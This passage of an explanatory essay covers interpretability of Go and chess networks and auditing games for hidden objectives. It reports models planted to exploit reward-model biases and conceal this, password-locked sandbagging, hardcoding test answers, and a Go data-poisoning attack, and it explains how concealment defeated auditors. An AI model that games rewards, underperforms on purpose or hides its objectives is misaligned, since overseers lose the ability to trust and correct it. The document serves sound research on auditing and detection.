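Changing only 1,805 numbers (5 × 19 × 19) in channel 118 is enough to make the network avoid a ladder that works.

However, channel 118 does not detect ladders. When Du moved a black stone to remove the ladder, the network's preferred moves changed completely, but the channel barely changed. Some other part of the network must recognise the ladder, and Du did not trace it. Du also looked for what produces the channel's contents and identified 154 contributing channels, counted separately in each layer. Together they reproduced 31.5% of the breaker's effect, about two fifths of the share that channel 118 accounts for.

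The rest of the process is spread across many channels. Du patched each of the 256 channels through the whole network and found that 104 had an effect below 1%. Du takes this to suggest that a major part of the network plays no role, but the other 152 channels, more than half, each had an effect of at least 1%. Du judged that a full map would take too much computing power and would be too large to mean much.

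Some channels seemed to play out the ladder step by step when Du displayed their activations, as if the network were searching. Patching showed that these channels did not influence the judgement. An inspector who relied on the pictures would have reported a search that does not drive the move. The same caution applies to an attention map from a Go network in the 2024 study *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. The map highlights three stones under attack and the distant stone that would save them. A player would look at the same stones, but the map alone doesn't prove that the network's move depends on them.

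Because the judgement forms so early, Du concludes that Leela Zero reads ladders with simple rules. This may hold only for short distances. Information travels at most two points per layer, or about ten points in five layers, so a breaker on the far side of the board cannot have affected the point where the ladder starts by then. Sorting the test positions by distance would show whether later layers make the judgement when the breaker is far away.

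The study covers only ladders running in one direction. A convolutional network has to learn each of the four directions separately, although follow-up work by two of Du's collaborators found similar early channels for the other three. Du also used only two starting lengths, because the network was much less accurate on shorter and longer ladders, whereas a person who understands ladders can read one of any length. Du suspects that the network does poorly on long ladders because players almost never play them out, so they rarely appeared in training.

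### Chains that form a loop

Leela Zero has another weakness with rare shapes. Strong Go networks misjudge a large chain that loops round and connects to itself, rating it as safe when the opponent can surround and capture it. Wang and colleagues exposed this by training a program to beat KataGo, and that program also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero without further training. A Go expert on the team beat Leela Zero by hand using the same strategy, so the program's win rate was probably low more because it was tuned to KataGo than because Leela Zero judges these shapes better.

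The mistake is easy to see. In one game the team analysed, KataGo could have saved its chain with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. Du knew of the weakness and suggested explaining it by studying how the network counts liberties.

Wang and colleagues did a preliminary study of KataGo's internals. They made pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two, with the loop complete in one and broken in the other. The change did not affect the best move or the safety of any chain, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. Comparing the activations layer by layer, the team found that two or three of the 256 channels in layer 26 differed across the entire board. This difference disappeared when the loop was broken in both positions and only an irrelevant stone changed.

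The same channels stood out when the team compared KataGo before and after its developer, David Wu, added training games that started from positions with loops. That makes a link to the weakness more likely, but the team used only a few positions and did not patch the channels. The team says the channels may not be the root cause. They could just carry KataGo's estimate of who is winning, which is very different for the two boards. The sign of their activations depends on whose turn it is, which fits this explanation. Patching the channels would show whether KataGo's evaluation depends on them, and patching earlier layers could show where the error begins.

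No later study appears to have found the cause of the weakness by examining the network's internals. Wu hypothesizes that information passes around the loop and the network can't tell when it has returned to a point it has already counted. If a loop has five liberties, a person counts five and stops on reaching the first stone again, but a network that passes a running total from stone to stone would have ten after two laps. A commenter under Du's post thinks researchers should start with eyes, the empty spaces that a group of stones encloses. A group with two eyes is permanently safe because the opponent can't fill both, so counting one eye twice would make a doomed group look safe.

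Experiments that don't examine the networks' internals have narrowed the possible causes of misjudged loops. Wu had suspected the convolutional design, in which information spreads from neighbour to neighbour. But in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a strong transformer for Go, and it misjudged loops even on an 11×11 board. Tseng and colleagues now suspect training by self-play, where the program meets only opponents that play as it does. This is compatible with Wu's hypothesis of a faulty way of counting, which a transformer could also learn.

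Newer KataGo networks that had much more of the special training still lost to variations of the attack. An inspector who had seen the suspicious channels change after training might have concluded too early that the weakness was gone.

### Where an inspector would have had to look

Ladders were a known problem, so Du knew which positions to build. A weakness involving loops was harder to suspect, because a list of concepts from Go manuals would include liberties, eyes and ladders but not loops. A player who counts liberties correctly does not need a concept of a loop. Wang and colleagues say they did not know of the weakness until they had trained their attacker.

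An inspector could have tested for liberties, a concept every Go player knows, and still missed the weakness. Suppose a probe reads the number of liberties from the network and is wrong only on large loops, which occur in one test position in 1,000. Its accuracy would be 99.9%, and the inspector would probably move on. The same probe could have exposed the weakness if the inspector had looked at its largest errors, as McGrath and colleagues did with AlphaZero. To test for the weakness directly, the inspector would only need to suspect that the network might miscount large chains, because a simple program can count liberties exactly and another can generate large chains of every shape, including loops that rarely arise in play.

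The commenter under Du's post gives reason to suspect that, citing earlier reports of positions where Leela Zero failed to detect that a large group was one move from capture. But the commenter also expects the network to track something messier than the literal liberty count, such as the number of moves a capture would take. Capturing a group with two liberties may take three moves if the opponent must first make a connecting move. Many of the probe's largest errors might then be harmless, and someone would have to sort through them. KataGo was vulnerable even though it received liberty counts as an input.

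Another approach is to change one stone in a way that should not affect the result and look for large jumps in the evaluation. The inspector can do this without first suspecting a problem with liberties. Du's rotated boards apply the same idea to the whole position, and the pairs that Wang and colleagues built show that it works for loops. But Wang and colleagues already knew which weakness to target. Without that knowledge, an inspector would have to try many changes and check each time that the result stayed the same.

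A strong engine may not be a reliable judge of that here, because it may make the same mistake. Wang and colleagues took five positions where KataGo had one last chance to save the game and let it search a billion steps in each. It chose a losing move every time. A person counting liberties would be a better referee. A second engine trained by self-play might not be, since ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program, also lost some games to the same attacker.

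These cases show that an error can be easy to recognize but hard to find. Enthusiasts and professionals used KataGo as a playing partner and analysis tool for years after its release in 2019, yet as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had ever exploited the weakness. The cases don't prove that inspection would have missed these errors, because nobody is known to have audited a Go network for such errors before the attack.

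## Whether an audit needs human words for what a network represents

When a Go program misjudges a loop of stones, anyone who can count liberties can see what is wrong. Another failure might stem from an idea that no player has named, so an auditor can't rely on every failure being this easy to understand. How much this matters depends on how much of a network's computation the auditor has to put into words, and researchers disagree considerably about that.

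### The conjecture that concepts become alien

Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI, conjectured that a network's concepts become clearer as the network approaches human skill and more foreign once the network surpasses it. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, described the conjecture in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). He wrote the post after many exchanges with Olah but warned that the post is his own interpretation of Olah's views.

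In Olah's account, the simplest models are easy to interpret, since each coefficient of a linear regression has a plain meaning. Somewhat larger models are much harder to interpret because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. Still larger models can express the proper concepts, which makes them easier to interpret. Olah's example is InceptionV1, an image classifier that he found easier to interpret than the less advanced AlexNet. He expects this trend to stop around human level, as models start to use concepts that are "still crisp but now quite alien".

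The image classifiers support only the rising part of this curve. Chess gives that part some support too, since McGrath and colleagues found that many human concepts became easier to read from AlphaZero as it trained. But no study appears to have followed one program past human strength and used the same method throughout to count how many of its features people could name.

The drift away from human ideas that *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* describes may not be evidence of alien concepts. The paper rates its network at 2750 in ordinary chess but reports that the network plays closer to amateur level in Chess960, where human concepts are also harder to read. Concepts that were alien because of superior skill should be most noticeable where the network plays best, so the Chess960 result looks more like confusion.

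An alien concept and a confused one can look the same to an inspector, because neither has a name. The BT4 feature for the enemy queen's mate threats, which is active on only a tenth of the squares that fit its label, could be either. An inspector could try to tell them apart by looking for a short program that predicts where the feature is active in new positions. An alien concept would follow some rule that the program could express, whereas a confused one would need a long list of unrelated cases.

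Researchers could test Olah's whole conjecture by taking saved versions of one network, from beginner's strength to well beyond grandmaster, and breaking each into sparse features with equal sparsity and error. Strong players would try to name a random sample of the features, and the researchers would look for short programs that predict the rest. If Olah is right, the share of features that players can name should rise and then fall as the network gets stronger, while the share that short programs can predict should stay high.

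Hubinger doubts that the final decline is inevitable. He attributes it to relying on a human overseer, and thinks an "amplified" overseer, a person assisted by AI, could plausibly keep up. Chess players already work this way when they check their ideas with an engine. But the assistant must be reliable where the person is not, and several Go programs shared the same weakness in handling loops.

### Coining words for machine concepts

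If some of a network's concepts are alien, an auditor might try to translate them into human ones, a problem set out in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano and colleagues, 2021). A chess example shows why this is hard. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a network treats White's king as safe, but the network represents only unfamiliar quantities relevant to the king's safety. The auditor could train a translator on positions where grandmasters agree about the king. A translator that reports what the network's quantities imply would do well on these positions, but so would one that predicts what a grandmaster would say. The two would differ only where grandmasters are wrong, which is where the auditor most needs to know what the network represents and has no correct answers to check against.

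Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing new words for machine concepts. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, so even a concept both seem to share will differ on inspection. They also expect the gap to widen as machines become superhuman. Their example is AlphaGo's surprising 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. They suppose the move reflected a general pattern that people don't yet understand. This is a guess, since AlphaGo also searches, and a search can find a surprising move without a new concept.

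A new word for a network's concept can keep an inspector from assuming that it matches a human one exactly. In 2017 OpenAI researchers found a single activation that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a sentiment neuron. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that a new name would have reminded people that it only partly matched human sentiment. A new name for BT4's mate-threat feature would have the same benefit. But Hewitt and his colleagues concede that people can refer to a concept without understanding it.

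Their method works on language models, which store each word or part of a word as a vector called an embedding. The researchers add a new word with its own embedding and use it in prompts such as "Give me a *w* answer", where *w* is the new word. Each prompt comes with a chosen response that shows the concept and a rejected one that doesn't. Training changes only the new embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

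In a follow-up, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, minimised a loss that amounts to

−log σ(β(*r*₊ − *r*₋)) − log σ(β*r*₊)

Here *r*₊ is how much the log probability of the chosen response has risen since training began, *r*₋ is the same for the rejected response, β is a constant and σ again maps a number into the range from 0 to 1. The printed formula has a plus sign where comparing the two changes requires a minus. The first term rewards the model for favouring the chosen response over the rejected one, and the second rewards it for making the chosen response more likely, regardless of the rejected one. At the start both changes are 0 and the loss is about 1.39. With β = 1, if the chosen response becomes 2.7 times as likely and the rejected one 2.7 times less likely, the loss falls to about 0.44.

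The 2025 position paper reports three small experiments with Gemma, an open language model from Google. In two of them, the model learned a new word for a human concept. One word was for keeping to a requested length. The ordinary model never complied with requests for answers of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words, but it complied much more often when the request included the new word. The other word was for variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, the ordinary model nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number. Adding the new word raised this chance substantially.

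The third experiment tried to convey a concept from the model to people, which is the direction an auditor needs. Gemma scored its own responses, and the researchers trained a word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. When asked for an answer that was extremely good in this new sense, Gemma wrote effusively. When asked for one that was extremely *not* good, it refused to give a tiramisu recipe, and its lowest-scoring responses were often refusals. The average scores were 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5. The word evidently captured part of how the model scored responses, but people could have learned the same thing by reading the scored responses.

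In the follow-up, a model trained to respond to a new word could often describe it, although nobody had trained it on a description. To check a description, the researchers put it into the prompt in place of the word and measured how far it moved the responses from the model's usual behaviour (0%) to that of the training examples (100%).

| Concept behind the word | New word | Model's long description | Best one-word synonym |
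|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

This check is attractive to an auditor because it doesn't rely on whether an explanation sounds right, but it can still give a misleading explanation a high score. The description for wrong answers was an instruction to reply with random words or strings of characters, which is more extreme than giving wrong answers and probably explains the score of 127%. The model also used "like" far more often when prompted with the new word, but its description of that word recovered only a third of the effect.

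Some descriptions changed how models behaved but meant little to people. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produces very short answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. For a different Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same request cut the median response from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such terms machine-only synonyms. An auditor given "lack" as an explanation could confirm that it had an effect without knowing why.

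People had chosen all seven concepts in advance, so the table doesn't show that the method can convey an alien one. The closest test used a word for responses that are more probable than a reference answer under a stronger Gemini model. A person would struggle to say what such responses have in common. The word succeeded on 67% of prompts, compared with 28% when Gemma saw examples instead. Gemma had learned at least part of the concept, but the experiment did not try to teach it to people.

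Chess networks don't process words, but Maia-2 has a learned vector for each rating band, similar to an embedding, that changes how its attention heads process the board. Researchers could freeze the network, train one extra vector on moves that illustrate an AlphaZero concept, and compare the network's play with and without it. The vector would be a label they could switch on and off. It would come without a verbal explanation, so people would have to learn what it means from examples, as the grandmasters did.

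Some argue that no new words are needed, because ordinary language can describe any concept at enough length. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that this may be true but think the descriptions would be too cumbersome to use. The low scores of the language models that Press and Golubev tested show that even short descriptions are hard to get right in chess. An explanation could also pass their test without matching anything the engine computes.

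### Looking only for properties that have names

An auditor may not need to translate most of what a network represents into human words. Throwing a game means the same thing at a rating of 1500 as at 3500, and an auditor doesn't have to understand all of a program's good moves to establish that it throws games. The properties that matter most for safety, such as a hidden goal or deliberate underperformance, already have names, and researchers can create examples of them to train probes on. A system that hides something must also choose when to hide it, for instance by detecting that it is being tested. Tests are a human activity, so human concepts should describe them fairly well. If so, the difficulty of an audit depends much more on the property being audited than on the system's skill.

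The study of look-ahead in Leela partly supports this view. Jenner had assumed that finding evidence of search would require understanding the network, but he and his colleagues found good evidence of look-ahead fairly easily and made little progress on how Leela works. So researchers can detect a property they can name even if they can't describe the algorithm behind it, though here they relied on knowing the solutions.

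Maia-2 is the closest chess example of a system that plays below its knowledge, since it blunders at a low rating setting in positions it can solve at a high one. Probes detect the same threats at every setting, and Jiao and colleagues report that a probe trained at one setting remains accurate at the others. They then retrained only the final layer, which holds 8.2% of the parameters. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Most of the gain remained when the training used only activations from the highest setting. The earlier layers must therefore have contained most of what the better moves required. The researchers established this with ordinary concepts such as a threat to a piece.

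The training did require correct moves, which came from Maia-2's own choices at its highest setting and were confirmed by an engine. A final layer trained for one concept did much worse on others. An auditor who had only the weakened version and no engine would not have those correct moves. Nothing was hidden either, since the rating is an open input and Maia-2 plays badly to match the moves of weaker players.

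The main objection to the optimistic view is that a network can encode a named property through concepts that have no names. Suppose a program deliberately loses only when some unnamed positional feature is present, and does so by choosing a slightly inferior plan. To train a probe for deliberate losing, the auditor would collect examples that people can recognise, such as leaving a queen to be captured. The probe might learn to detect abandoned queens and miss the inferior plans.

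An auditor could eventually detect the loss of strength from game results, but only if they could recognise the feature and so separate the games that have it from those that don't. If the feature lowers the program's score from 55% to 50%, the auditor needs about 1,600 games of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level (fewer if many games are drawn).

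A goal may be even harder to find, because a network might not store it anywhere. This is one reason Jenner considers the chess result only mildly useful for AI safety. Researchers worry about learned search mainly because a system might combine a general search procedure with an explicit goal, which people could then find and perhaps replace. Jenner thinks Leela is unlikely to work this way. Its search, if it has one, could consist of chess-specific rules with no representation of the aim of winning, so an inspector might not find that aim even though the network plays to win.

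Another of his reasons is that he knows of no convincing safety use for a vague, high-level understanding of an algorithm on its own. Probes may be an easier way to find the parts of a network that matter for safety. A rough account could contribute to a complete understanding of neural networks, but he thinks that goal is very distant. He also admits that he chose the project partly because it seemed fun, and that he hadn't thought in much detail about how it would help with safety.

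He is more hopeful about one of its techniques, filtering positions with a weaker network, because it isolates what the stronger network does better. An auditor could use the same filter to concentrate on the moves where superhuman skill makes a difference. The filter would show where ordinary concepts are most likely to be inadequate, though it wouldn't explain the moves.

### Tests with a planted answer

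Arguments about what an auditor can find are easier to settle when someone already knows what there is to find. Hubinger's 2019 post describes an "auditing game" that Olah's team was using for this purpose. One researcher alters an image classifier, for example by making it label pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another must find the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the classifier's errors.

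Researchers at Anthropic ran such a game on a language model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). They planted an objective in the model, and four teams tried to discover it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the training that planted it. The model first trained on artificial documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models favour answers that recommend films, for example, or use needless decimal places. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

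*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective in a large network. People can therefore uncover a hidden objective without understanding most of what the network computes. However, this objective had a short description in English, and four teams are too few to estimate a success rate.

In the replication, researchers planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The model also exploited biases that they had held back from the later stages of training, which suggests that it had learned a general tendency to do what reward models rate highly, not just separate habits. After they trained it not to reveal the objective, it almost never did so to an automated questioner, even one that already had this information.

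The researchers then examined the model with a sparse autoencoder trained on the original Llama. One of the 20 most active features responded where the model recommended a film, added a needless decimal or exploited several other biases. It also responded to the training documents about the biases. In the original model, the feature was active mainly on chemistry and other technical text. An auditor who named it from that text would probably have called it something like "scientific content" and not looked further. The odd mix of places where it became active linked it to the objective, and no existing label helped to identify that link. The researchers already knew the objective when they noticed this, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

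*AuditBench* repeats this kind of test on a larger scale. It plants 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret preference for one country's interests. It uses two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model to conceal it, which gives 56 models. The auditor is a language model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It questions a model, uses one additional tool and then makes ten guesses. It succeeds if any guess is right.

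Using only ordinary conversation, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most successful tool, which had no access to the model's internals, raised this to 58.0% by using a second language model to write varied text for the target to continue. Tools that read or altered activations raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered success by three to four percentage points on models with the more robust training against confession. In the hardest group, the auditor averaged 22.2% across all tools.

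In one failure, the auditor had suitable words for what the network represented but still didn't form the right hypothesis. Some models had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. Sparse features with clear English labels pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a strong hint, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. A more capable auditor might have caught it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues write that how a tool is packaged for the auditor matters as much as the technique behind it, though this may become less true as auditors improve.

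Even human auditors have had difficulty detecting deliberate underperformance. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five language models, two of which performed below their ability on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not underperform deliberately but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the two underperforming models. It found one, missed one and wrongly flagged the other three. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, the same score it would have got by flagging every model without examining any.

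Probes for deception correctly flagged one of the two underperforming models, but the double negatives also triggered them. Training a model on a single correct answer to a test question was the most effective method, and it restored the full performance of both underperforming models. It also improved some models that weren't underperforming, so it was better at removing underperformance than at detecting it. Taylor and colleagues caution that ten models, including those from a practice round, and one team of auditors are too few to give reliable detection rates.

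The correct answers for this training came from Claude Opus 4.1, a stronger model. An auditor has no such source of answers for a system that outperforms every person and system available to them. Retraining Maia-2's final layer has the same limitation. In chess, the auditor could get around it when the right move forces mate, but not when it is a quiet positional move.

These tests are evidence against the simplest form of the optimistic view, because auditors often missed properties that anyone could name. They also don't support the objection about unnamed concepts, because every planted behaviour began as an English description, and Haiku 4.5 is probably more capable than the Llama model it audited. The failures came from concealment, distracting habits and poor guesses.

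### What a test in chess would require

Nobody appears to have published an equivalent for a game-playing network, but the format has been used outside language models. *Who’s the Evil Twin?* (2025) had one team plant undesired behaviour and another look for it in pairs of networks, including convolutional ones, the type that AlphaZero uses. In Go, *AI Data poisoning attack* (2020) tried to plant a hidden sequence of moves through the training data, but it studied the attack and not auditing. It reports that adding games won by the sequence would not be enough. Most open-source Go programs choose moves by a cautious estimate that penalises lines the search has hardly explored. Anyone who plants a behaviour in a network therefore has to check that it still appears when the program uses search.

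A useful chess test would include two kinds of planted flaw. Experimenters would train some networks to play slightly inferior moves in positions people can easily describe, such as those where both sides have castled queenside. In other networks, the trigger would be a concept vector of the kind Schut and colleagues extracted from AlphaZero. The experimenters would run a separate network on each training position, measure its activations along the vector and substitute an inferior move whenever the value was in the top 5%. They would then know exactly which positions trigger the behaviour, even if nobody could say what those positions have in common. If auditors found the first kind of trigger much more often than the second, although both occurred equally often and weakened play equally, that would be good evidence that a lack of human words for a trigger limits an audit.

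The planting would have to change the value head as well as the policy network. Otherwise the program would recommend moves that it also evaluates as inferior, and an auditor could find the trigger by listing these contradictions. Planting should begin early in training, because Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues warn that a brief round of training at the end may leave traces that are unusually easy to detect. Some networks should contain a few harmless oddities instead of a plant, so that the test also measures false accusations.

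The auditors would have to be weaker than the program and have no engine of equal or greater strength. That rules out Stockfish, other Leela networks and a clean copy of the network under audit, so the paired format would reveal too much. The network's own search is a less obvious problem, because the network plays much better with it than without it. The experimenters could forbid search, or treat network and search as one system and make sure the plant affects both. They would keep a strong engine to confirm that the planted moves are worse.

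Auditors should be scored on how well their submissions predict the network's inferior moves in positions they have never seen, whether they submit an English sentence, a short program or a direction in activation space. A direction that predicts these moves accurately would count as a success even if nobody could describe it in words. To measure how much inspecting the activations helps, the experimenters could give a second group of auditors the network's games but not its activations. If one group succeeded half the time and the other 80% of the time, the experimenters would need about 40 audits in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.
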